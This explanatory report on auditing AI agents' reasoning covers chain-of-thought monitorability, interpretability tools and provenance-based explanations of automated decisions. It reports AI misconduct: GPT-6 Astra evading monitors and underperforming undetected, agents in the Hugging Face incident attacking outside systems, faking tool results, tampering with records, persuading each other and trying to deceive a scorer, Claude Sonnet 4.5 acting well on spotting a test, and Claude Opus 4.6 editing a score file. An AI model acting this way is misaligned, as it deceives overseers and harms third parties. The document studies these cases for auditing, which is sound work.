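Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning does not explain its answer unless someone has verified it. A model's computation runs through many components in parallel, while the written reasoning is a single sequence of steps, so the text may leave out much of what produced the answer. In one of their examples, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction, so its answer cannot have come from the steps as written. They also found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treated it as a way to interpret models.

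In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues defend chains of thought as evidence. Their main argument is that a standard language model can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence before it produces each token, so to solve a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Part of the reasoning must therefore pass through the text. On easier tasks, the model often writes out its reasoning even though it may not need to. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile" because new training methods or model designs could remove it.

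The hint experiments support Barez and colleagues, since the models didn't mention hints that had changed their answers. They are weaker evidence on the argument from necessity, because the models could use the hints without writing out their reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tests that argument more directly. On tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models could hide their aims from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. *Thought Anchors* partly supports both sides, because it finds that some sentences in the reasoning clearly affect the answer while others barely do.

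The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text can explain a decision, which requires it to report what produced that decision. Korbak and colleagues ask whether reading it can help detect bad behaviour, for which a few revealing sentences may be enough. An auditor can accept both positions and treat any mention of M in the analyst's reasoning as a good lead to test with twenty reruns. The note may still have been the cause even if the reasoning doesn't mention M. This is especially true of the supplier advice, because a model could compare three short documents without writing anything down.

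### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Monitorability is the extent to which a person or another model can tell from a chain of thought what a model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a late-2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reported that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier. It found no substantial overall loss of monitorability from training models to reason, but on some questions with planted hints, the reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

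OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of the flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

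The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, but if Astra were only writing less, the gap should mostly disappear when comparing outputs of similar length.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That figure would be less reassuring if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, because they might miss more misbehaviour in a model that is harder to monitor.

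OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. It infers that evasion may be a risk mainly in tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument from necessity.

A change in model design could weaken that argument. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it writes each token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that called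 chains of thought valuable but fragile.

The results of a faithfulness test apply only to the model tested. In the supplier case, if the IT department moves the analyst from Sol to Astra, an engineer should repeat the hint tests before anyone relies on the new model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### What poker-playing agents say, believe and do

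The tests so far examine one model at a time. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to respond to one another. Six language models, all released in 2025, played Texas Hold'em poker against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles of play. Each player has two private cards. After a first round of betting, the dealer reveals shared cards in three stages, called the flop, the turn and the river.

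For every decision, the software recorded three things about the agent:

- **What it said:** a short reason, written before the move, with a structured record of the claims behind it.
- **What it believed:** a profile of each opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. The agent updated the profiles after each hand and read them before each move.
- **What it did:** for example, whether it folded or raised.

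The software also calculated facts about the game, including the agent's chance of winning. Language models acting as auditors then judged whether each explanation fitted the move and these facts, and a fixed set of rules provided a second check. Both checks labelled an explanation "rationalised" if, for example, it contradicted the move or gave an implausible justification.

| Stage | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the auditors | Rationalised, according to the rules |
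|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Flop | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| River | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. But their audit tests whether an explanation fits the situation, not whether the stated reason influenced the move. Auditors could therefore count an agent as rationalising when it had misjudged the odds and honestly reported its mistaken reasoning. The auditors were also less reliable after the shared cards appeared, so some of the measured drop in faithfulness may come from their mistakes.

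The test of beliefs is closer to a replay. The researchers changed one score in an opponent's profile, kept everything else the same and had the agent decide again:

p′ = σ(logit(p) ± 2.5)

Here p is the original score, between 0 and 1. The logit function converts it to a scale without upper or lower limits, and σ converts the result back. An aggressiveness score of 0.5 would become about 0.92 or 0.08. Changing the score for aggressiveness or risk tolerance altered about a quarter of decisions, and almost 90% of the shifts went in the expected direction. The written profiles therefore influenced the agents' play, much as M influenced the analyst. The experiment did not alter the stated reasons, so it does not show whether those reasons had any effect.

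The agents may have stated reasons and beliefs only because the software required them, and a model will supply both whether or not they mean anything. The researchers argue that the answers would then have looked much the same everywhere, whereas they varied between models and stages of the game. This is convincing for the profiles, because changing them changed the play. It is weaker for the reasons, since a model can give different reasons at each stage without reporting what guided it.

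At least 94% of the time, the auditors correctly judged whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait. When they scored how well a profile matched the opponent's behaviour, the agreement between their rankings and the game data ranged from close to almost none, depending on the model. A company that uses a model to check stated reasons should therefore ask it for simple verdicts, such as "contradicts the log", instead of scores out of ten.

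### Reasons written for other agents

Reasons can also change or disappear as agents pass work along. The analyst gave two reasons, but the writer's report included only the lawsuit, possibly because of the report's format. If the template requires a published source, the writer can cite the news story but not an internal memory note, so the officer would not see the reason based on the note even if the evidence for it was strong.

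METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives real examples from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked with a colleague from Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they communicated through an improvised message board.

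Agents sometimes used messages to persuade each other. One agent urged another to go through with an experiment that would almost certainly make the recipient fail its own task. It argued that the recipient's attempt was already spoiled and that the result "saves hundreds". The recipient first wrote that its gut feeling was not to waste its remaining budget, then repeated the argument about the greater benefit and agreed. A log of only the recipient's reasoning would make the decision look like its own idea, so an auditor also needs the incoming message to see where the reason came from. METR could not confirm that the recipient carried out the experiment.

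Other reasons served mainly to satisfy a procedure. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead, noting that no one had vetoed it. That was true, but it meant very little after so short a wait. Agents also described malicious changes to outside systems in harmless terms, such as "isolated diagnostics".

When an early organiser was running out of budget, it sent its notes to a successor with the same task and passed on a mistaken belief. In one message, it stated as fact that the benchmark's scorer was "strict causal", meaning that the scorer would read each agent's record to check how the agent had obtained its answer. The agents had inferred this from a research paper about the benchmark, but OpenAI's version included no such check. The successor later assigned many agents to projects for deceiving the scorer.

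### Reconstructing motives after the Hugging Face incident

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had unusually good records for an incident of this size, but all of them had gaps:

| Record | What survived | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Some messages went through other channels, and agents may have been able to alter the board before OpenAI copied it |
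| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, with their original chains of thought | Most lacked some activity, and at least 96 contained faked tool results |
| Times of individual actions | Exact times for 20 tool calls | Investigators estimated the rest |
| An earlier message board | Almost nothing | OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the system |

To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The faked tool results they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries.

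AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged each agent with every motive they inferred from its chain of thought. They tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

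The chains of thought were essential to this reconstruction. The agents had already worked out answers that the actual scorer would have accepted, so their actions alone could not explain why they kept trying to deceive it. Their reasoning showed that they expected a stricter check. The reasoning may also have been more trustworthy than the record of their actions, because at least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with that record but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR is unsure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents had no reason to expect a scorer to look there.

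METR is cautious about the motives. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail. Their AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The analysts also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that the analysts misled the investigators. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

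Even perfect tags would show only which motives the agents had written down. In the blackmail experiment, an obvious written motive had little effect on what the agent did. Researchers could test whether interest in the scorer drove the agents to attack by rebuilding the situation in a sealed simulation, removing the messages about the scorer and counting how many agents still joined in. METR could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to researchers after the incident.

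## What token-flow traces leave out of a model's reasoning

A token-flow trace records the text that entered a model and the text that left it on one run, but many different computations could produce the same output from the same input. METR was unsure of the agents' motives in the July 2026 attack despite unusually full records, and more text would not have removed all the doubt.

The trace contains the text the analyst received and the text it produced, but not what the model did in between. Any computation that produces that output from that input fits the trace, including ones that would have given the opposite advice if one word of the input had been different. Replays rule some of these out because each adds another input-output pair, but an engineer can try only a small number of inputs.

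Even a complete list of a model's inputs and outputs would not show how the model calculated those outputs, because there can be several ways to calculate the same function. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one gives the same result for every n as a program that calculates n(n + 1)/2. A language model gives probabilities instead of a single text, but the same argument applies.

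### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by using two paths at once, rather than by recalling a memorised table of sums or using the longhand method taught at school. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. One path makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

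When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found the same two paths as before in that conversation's calculation, so the model had not switched to the longhand method it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that included no explanations to imitate.

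An auditor with the log would have the question, the answer and the explanation, and all of them fit the longhand method. A wrong answer might not help either. The slips in this table are invented:

| Method | How it reaches 95 | A slip that would give 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Longhand | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Forgetting the carried 1 |
| Rough sum and last digit | Near 92 and ends in 5 | Estimating the sum as 88 |
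| Memorised table | Looks up 36 + 59 | A wrong entry in the table |

Someone who only needs this sum can check it with a calculator and ignore the method, but the method matters for sums that nobody has checked. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small model, studied by Quirke and Barez, that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through every digit. This happens in about one in 22,000 sums of random digits, so a test with 1,000 random sums would probably miss it. A researcher who knew how the model handled carrying would know to test such cases.

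### Agents whose logs do contain their reasons

Some agents don't have this problem. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a design that predates language models, stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to as separate entries. When something happens, the software looks for a plan that fits the event and whose conditions match the stored beliefs, and then carries it out. A BDI version of the analyst might contain:

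- **Belief:** the supplier delivers late (source: M).
- **Goal:** advise the officer on renewal.
- **Plan:** when asked about renewal, if the supplier delivers late, advise against it.

A log of these entries contains the program's reasons, because the program checks that same belief before it acts. The plan does not mention lawsuits, so an auditor can also rule out the news story (B) without a replay.

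*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns such logs into explanations. The software records events as the agent runs and rewrites them as a narrative in ordinary language. When a user asks about one event, the software returns only the earlier events causally linked to it. If a self-driving car has turned left, for example, the answer might include a new belief about traffic on the main road and the decision that followed.

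Yan and colleagues want explanations at three levels, for programmers, system designers and end users. Their prototype covers only the first two, because an explanation for end users also needs knowledge of the agent's field. The supplier would need an end-user explanation. The quality of the explanations also depends on how well developers define a causal link at each level, and the general framework leaves that definition open.

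A language-model agent can also keep written beliefs. The written profiles in *TriEx* influenced the agents' play, but the step from profile to move took place inside the model. In a BDI agent, the step from belief to action is a rule that anyone can read. If a BDI agent uses a language model to choose its plan, the log contains the agent's reasons only up to the request to the model.

### The dispute over attention weights

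To learn how a language model gets from its input to its output, researchers have to measure what happens inside it. Attention weights were an early candidate for what to measure. For each token it processes, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, which sets how much it draws on each. If a head gave the words of M a total weight of 0.7 and those of B only 0.05 just before the analyst wrote "not", someone might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that M was the reason.

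Jain and Wallace challenged this kind of inference in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks, which were common before today's language models, on tasks such as text classification. The attention weights often disagreed with other measures of a word's importance, and the researchers could often find very different weights that led to nearly the same prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in new weights for one prediction proves little. They instead trained whole networks to use different weights. When they gave these weights to a simpler network as a guide, it did worse than with the original weights, which suggests that the originals contained information about the task. They also argued that a second possible explanation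 does not make the first worthless.

Neither side's results carry over easily to current models, which have dozens of layers. After the first few layers, the position of each word also holds information from other words. A model that puts a high attention weight on the word "lawsuit" may therefore be using information that came from M. Attention weights show where information moved, but not what the information was or whether later layers used it.

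### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph follows the calculation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that revealed the two paths in the addition example. They could not simply list the model's neurons, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
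2. Run the model on one prompt and note which features are active.
3. Hold the attention weights at their values for that prompt, and add correction terms, called error nodes, for everything the features fail to reproduce. This "replacement model" now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature raised or lowered each later feature and the output.
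5. Remove the weak features and links. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.
6. Group related features by hand and label the groups.
7. Change some of these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In step 1, training minimises two things at once:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty

Here y is the output of the neurons in one layer, ŷ is the features' imitation of it, and the sum covers all layers. The penalty grows as more features become active, which keeps the graph small enough to read. In step 4, the strength of the link from feature s to feature t is:

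A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

a(s) is how active s is, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them. With attention held fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up. With invented numbers, if "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards "say Austin", it contributes 2. If "capital" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2, so "say Austin" receives 3.2 from the two.

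Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin", an answer it could have memorised from a similar sentence. The graph showed that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, although it also used a shortcut. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the reading of such graphs, cites a very similar result for the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

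Researchers also gave the model the symptoms of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that a model could reach this output by a superficial route or by one that resembles understanding, and that the graph can help distinguish the two. Here the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and these features led to the answer.

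When the model then gave its reasons, it named pre-eclampsia. That explanation matched the graph, but its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not. Both are fluent and plausible, so an auditor with only the text could not tell which one to trust.

### How much the graphs capture

Ameisen and colleagues published several checks of their method, mostly on a small test model with 18 layers:

| Check | Result |
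|---|---|
| How often did the second network predict the same next token as the model, without the corrections in step 3? | 50% |
| How large was the average error in imitating the neurons? | 11.5% for the small model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| In one sample graph, how much of the influence on the output could they trace all the way back to the prompt? | 61% |
| How well did the graphs' ranking of links match the measured effects of switching features off? | Correlation of 0.72 |

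The 50% comes from prompts that the model answered correctly but without much confidence, so the test was demanding. The 61% means that more than a third of the influence in that graph started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Those examples prove that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. In another medical example, the model suggested asking a patient about chest pain, and the graph did not make clear whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses.

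Holding attention fixed also hides some of the most interesting steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature linked to the label "(B)", but not how the model recognised that the date beside that label was correct. The supplier advice could be similar, since it depends heavily on which of three documents the model uses.

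A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it say it cannot answer, and a familiar name suppresses them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress those features, although the model did not know the answer.

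### Why interventions count for more

A feature that is active whenever a model gives a certain answer may be only a by-product. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The same problem applies to the probes Zheng and colleagues trained to find faulty steps, because a probe alone cannot show that the model uses what the probe detects.

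Researchers can test whether a feature affects the output by changing it and leaving the rest alone. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model completed the Dallas sentence with "Sacramento". When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the other condition it had considered. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18.

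An intervention can reveal a calculation that the text gives no hint of. The feature that handles 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the year for volume 36 of a journal in a reference list. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

These experiments work like a replay inside the model, so they share the weaknesses of a replay. If two paths are each enough to produce an answer, suppressing one may change nothing, as with the notes M and N. Researchers also often set a feature to the negative of its normal value, which may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although the pattern in the previous experiment predicts 92.

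Some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Their procedure also holds the earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. The graphs' predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after a change but much less accurate many layers later. An auditor can have more confidence in a broad claim, such as "the model used Texas as an intermediate step", than in the exact strength of each link.

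### Words that never reach the output

Gurnee and colleagues measured something simpler than a whole graph. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it never does so in the current text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses this average for each layer:

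J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

h(ℓ) is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at layer ℓ. h(final) is the state at the last layer, which determines the next token. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ shifts the final state, either at the same position in the text or at a later one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, so that it would capture a general tendency to mention a concept and not the role of that concept in one sentence. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words.

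Only a few of these word patterns are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the set of states that such small combinations can form. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, "8". After they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". They also replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" during questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so all four calculations had used the same stored concept.

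According to Anthropic, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the J-space's contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

In a blackmail test like the one in *Thought Branches*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened the executive. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An auditor tracing the original test would see only good behaviour. Replays would not help, because the scenario would look just as staged each time.

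Another example, from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, is weaker. The model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of the model's intentions, but the word might only reflect what the text was about. Anthropic's summary does not describe an intervention that would distinguish between these explanations.

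The lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. It also misses influences that bypass the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and internally replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Likewise, M could have affected the analyst's advice even if the lens never listed "late". Anthropic obtained these findings on its own models, but it has released the code and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers can check the method.

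### Thousands of calls and no access

The company in the supplier case could do very little of this because it rents its models, and providers normally return text, not activations. Researchers outside the major developers usually work with open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, uses Google's small Gemma-2-2B and a public set of about 2.5 million features. The company could study an open model in place of the analyst's model, but two models that give the same advice may reach it in different ways.

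Even with full access, the time needed to interpret the graphs would be a problem. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the analyst's input could contain 6,000 tokens. Each graph also explains only one token of the output, so the engineer would have to pick a decisive one, such as "not" in "do not renew". At three hours per call, a run with 1,000 calls would take 3,000 hours, or well over a year of one person's working time. Automated methods such as *ADAG* may reduce the time needed, but longer inputs also make the graphs more complicated.

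Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) that methods designed for single models are poorly suited to systems of agents, whose decisions build on one another and depend on changing circumstances. In the supplier case, even a perfect account of the analyst's call would not explain how M got into the memory three months earlier, or why the coordinator approved the advice without asking for evidence. An auditor would need the trace to explain both, so measurements inside a model can supplement it but not replace it.

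### Agents that exchange hidden states

Everything so far assumes that agents send each other text. Some experimental systems let them send internal states instead. As a language model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at each layer. Together, these lists form the model's cache, which its attention heads use later.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a second model can use and merge it with the second model's own cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, in which each agent reasons by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input, without choosing tokens, and then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the final agent writes text. Both papers report better accuracy and faster answers than with text messages, because converting an internal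 state into words takes time and loses information.

If the supplier agents worked like LatentMAS, the trace would contain the accounts, B, M and the report, with no readable message in between. The coordinator's approval would not refer to any text that a person could check, and a manager who had to approve the analysis could not read it.

The software could still save the cache and hash it, and an engineer could test whether M influenced the report by running the next agent with and without the cache. But a cache takes up far more space than text. In a model with 36 layers that uses 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, at two bytes per number, every token takes up 36 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, compared with about four bytes as text. A message equivalent to 1,000 tokens would need about 147 megabytes.

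A reader also couldn't judge whether the message was accurate, exaggerated or unsupported. A method like the Jacobian lens might recover some of the words, but a reader couldn't tell from a list containing "late", "risk" and "supplier" whether the analyst reported late deliveries or ruled them out. A company that needs to explain its decisions has good reason to require text between agents, even if this makes the system somewhat slower and less accurate.

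### When a trace and replays are enough

Much practical work does not need an account of a model's internal mechanism. To repair the supplier system, an engineer has to find M, confirm with replays that it changed the advice, and correct it. A list of the model's active features would not improve the repair. Similarly, a good trace shows an auditor who approved the report and what they had read.

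The same applies to many legal questions, such as whether an action caused a loss, who had authority to take it, and whether the people involved took reasonable care. Courts have long decided such questions about employees from letters, minutes and testimony, without measuring anyone's brain activity. If the law required an explanation of every model's internal workings, a company could blame an unsolved scientific problem for failures caused by poor record-keeping.

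This reply is strong for questions about a single past decision, but weaker for questions about how the model will behave in new situations or whether it worked the way its explanation describes.

| Question | Are a trace and replays enough? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Did M change the advice? | Yes, if the company kept the inputs and can still run the same model | – |
| Who approved the advice, and what had they read? | Yes, the trace is enough | – |
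| Would any negative note, however trivial, have had the same effect? | Partly, since each set of replays tests only one note | An internal account that suggests which notes to test |
| Did the analyst reach its advice in the way that its reasoning describes? | Partly, since replays can expose an influence that it left out | Attribution graphs, for short inputs |
| Does the analyst behave well only when it recognises a test? | Not if the replays also look like tests | Suppressing the relevant patterns, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
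| Is "do not renew" the right decision? | No | Evidence about the supplier |

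## Writing the explanation for its reader

The company now knows what the analyst read, that memory note M changed the analyst's advice, and who approved the result. It still has to explain this to people who need to know different things. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022) list decision-makers, recipients of decisions, auditors and regulators among those who need explanations of automated decisions. In the supplier case, the engineer who repairs the system needs one too.

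### What to tell each reader

To reproduce the failure, an engineer needs the analyst's exact input, the model version and settings, and the replay counts for every combination of inputs. The engineer also needs the history of M, because the note N, which another agent derived from M, may still be in the memory. The names in the misread email (E) don't affect the repair, so the company can leave them out, along with any argument about legal blame.

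An auditor checks conduct, so an account written for one should cover who delegated the work, which permissions and policies were in force, what the head of purchasing saw before approving the termination letter, and how the company protected the log against changes. It should list the gaps, such as deleted texts or a model version that the provider withdrew before the replays. It can omit the details of the repair, but it must include any evidence against its conclusion.

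The supplier mainly wants to know whether the decision was right and what it can do if it wasn't. It needs to know which information counted against it, whether that information was correct, what would have led to a different result, and which person can change the decision. Agent names, model settings and hashes would distract from this.

All three readers also need to know which statements come from the log (recorded), which from a test or judgement (inferred) and which from an agent's own word (declared). An engineer or auditor can work with these labels and references to log entries, but a letter to the supplier has to show the difference through its choice of verbs.

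| Origin | For the engineer or auditor | For the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | "The analyst's input contained M (log entry 2)" | "The system read a note that you deliver late" |
| Inferred | "Without M, 'do not renew' fell from 9 to 2 of 10 runs" | "Our tests indicate that this note changed the advice" |
| Declared | "The writer cited B" | "The system's report gave the lawsuit as the reason" |

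These distinctions are easy to lose in editing. "The analyst advised against renewal because of the note" sounds as certain as "the analyst read the note", but the first statement is based on a few replays and the second on the log.

### The supplier decision, explained twice

The purchasing officer has to decide what to do next, and could receive this account:

> The report of 4 June advised you not to renew the contract and cited a lawsuit against the supplier. The lawsuit exists, but our tests indicate that the advice changed because the system had also read a note saying the supplier delivers late. It advised against renewal in 9 of 10 test runs with that note and in 2 of 10 without it. The note is false. An AI agent wrote it in March after misreading an email about another company. According to the delivery records, this supplier was on time. We have corrected the note and withdrawn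 a second one that relied on it. We cannot tell you how the model weighed the documents. We ask you to decide again, using the accounts, the delivery records and the court filing.

The supplier could receive this one:

> We decided not to renew your contract after an AI system advised against it. Our head of purchasing approved the letter to you. The system had read a note in our files that you deliver late. The note was wrong, because it came from a message about another company. Our tests indicate that without the note, the system would probably have advised us to renew. The system's report gave the lawsuit against you as its reason, but in our tests the lawsuit made little or no difference. Our head of purchasing will review the decision by 30 June and can reverse it. Please send her your delivery records and anything else you want her to consider.

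The company's lawyers might prefer a shorter letter that mentions only the lawsuit. Even if every sentence in it were true and the lawsuit were a good reason to end the contract, the supplier would put its effort into settling the lawsuit and never learn of the false note. If the head of purchasing reviews the case and still ends the contract because of the lawsuit, she should present this as a new decision, not as an explanation of the old one.

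### Filling in templates from a provenance graph

A company that makes thousands of decisions cannot write each explanation by hand. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) generated explanations from provenance records. They spent three months on the project with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

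Their test case was a fictitious lender. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that an applicant will not repay. The software rejects applications above 50% and approves those up to 20%, and a simulated loan officer decides the rest. In two workshops with experts from the regulator, the researchers collected questions that people might ask about a decision, grouped them, wrote sample answers and worked out which records each answer would need.

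This produced 13 categories of explanation. Eight address an applicant's concerns, such as whether a human took part, where the data came from and whether they were up to date. The other five address the lender's, such as who chose the training data and how often someone checks the model's accuracy.

Each explanation comes from a template with two parts. A query picks the relevant items out of the provenance graph, and those items fill the gaps in a prewritten text. If an applicant asks whether a machine alone made the decision, the query looks for a step led by a human. In the researchers' example, it finds a credit officer, and the answer gives the officer's staff number and lists the application, the automated recommendation, a credit reference and a credit score as the basis of the decision.

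The demonstration system could answer questions in eight of the 13 categories. Huynh and colleagues left out the three on fairness and bias because experts do not agree on how to define them. The other two needed records of human procedures outside the software.

The wording of a template can easily imply more than the graph contains. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that data may enter the system without influencing the decision, and that the model remains a black box. Saying that a decision was "based on" four documents suggests that all four mattered. In the supplier advice, the same wording would present the accounts, the news story and M as equal grounds. "The analyst received" is accurate for all three, and the company should keep "based on" for inputs whose influence it has tested.

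### Answering "why" and "why not"

Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, tie the explanation to a diagram of the work. Their coding agent follows a flowchart in a standard business notation, with stages such as running tests, analysing errors, applying a fix and checking it. The software that executes the flowchart also writes the provenance graph, so every action in the graph points back to a box in the diagram. Developers can then put several kinds of question to it:

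- **Why?** The query returns the chain of actions in order, with the tool, result and time of each.
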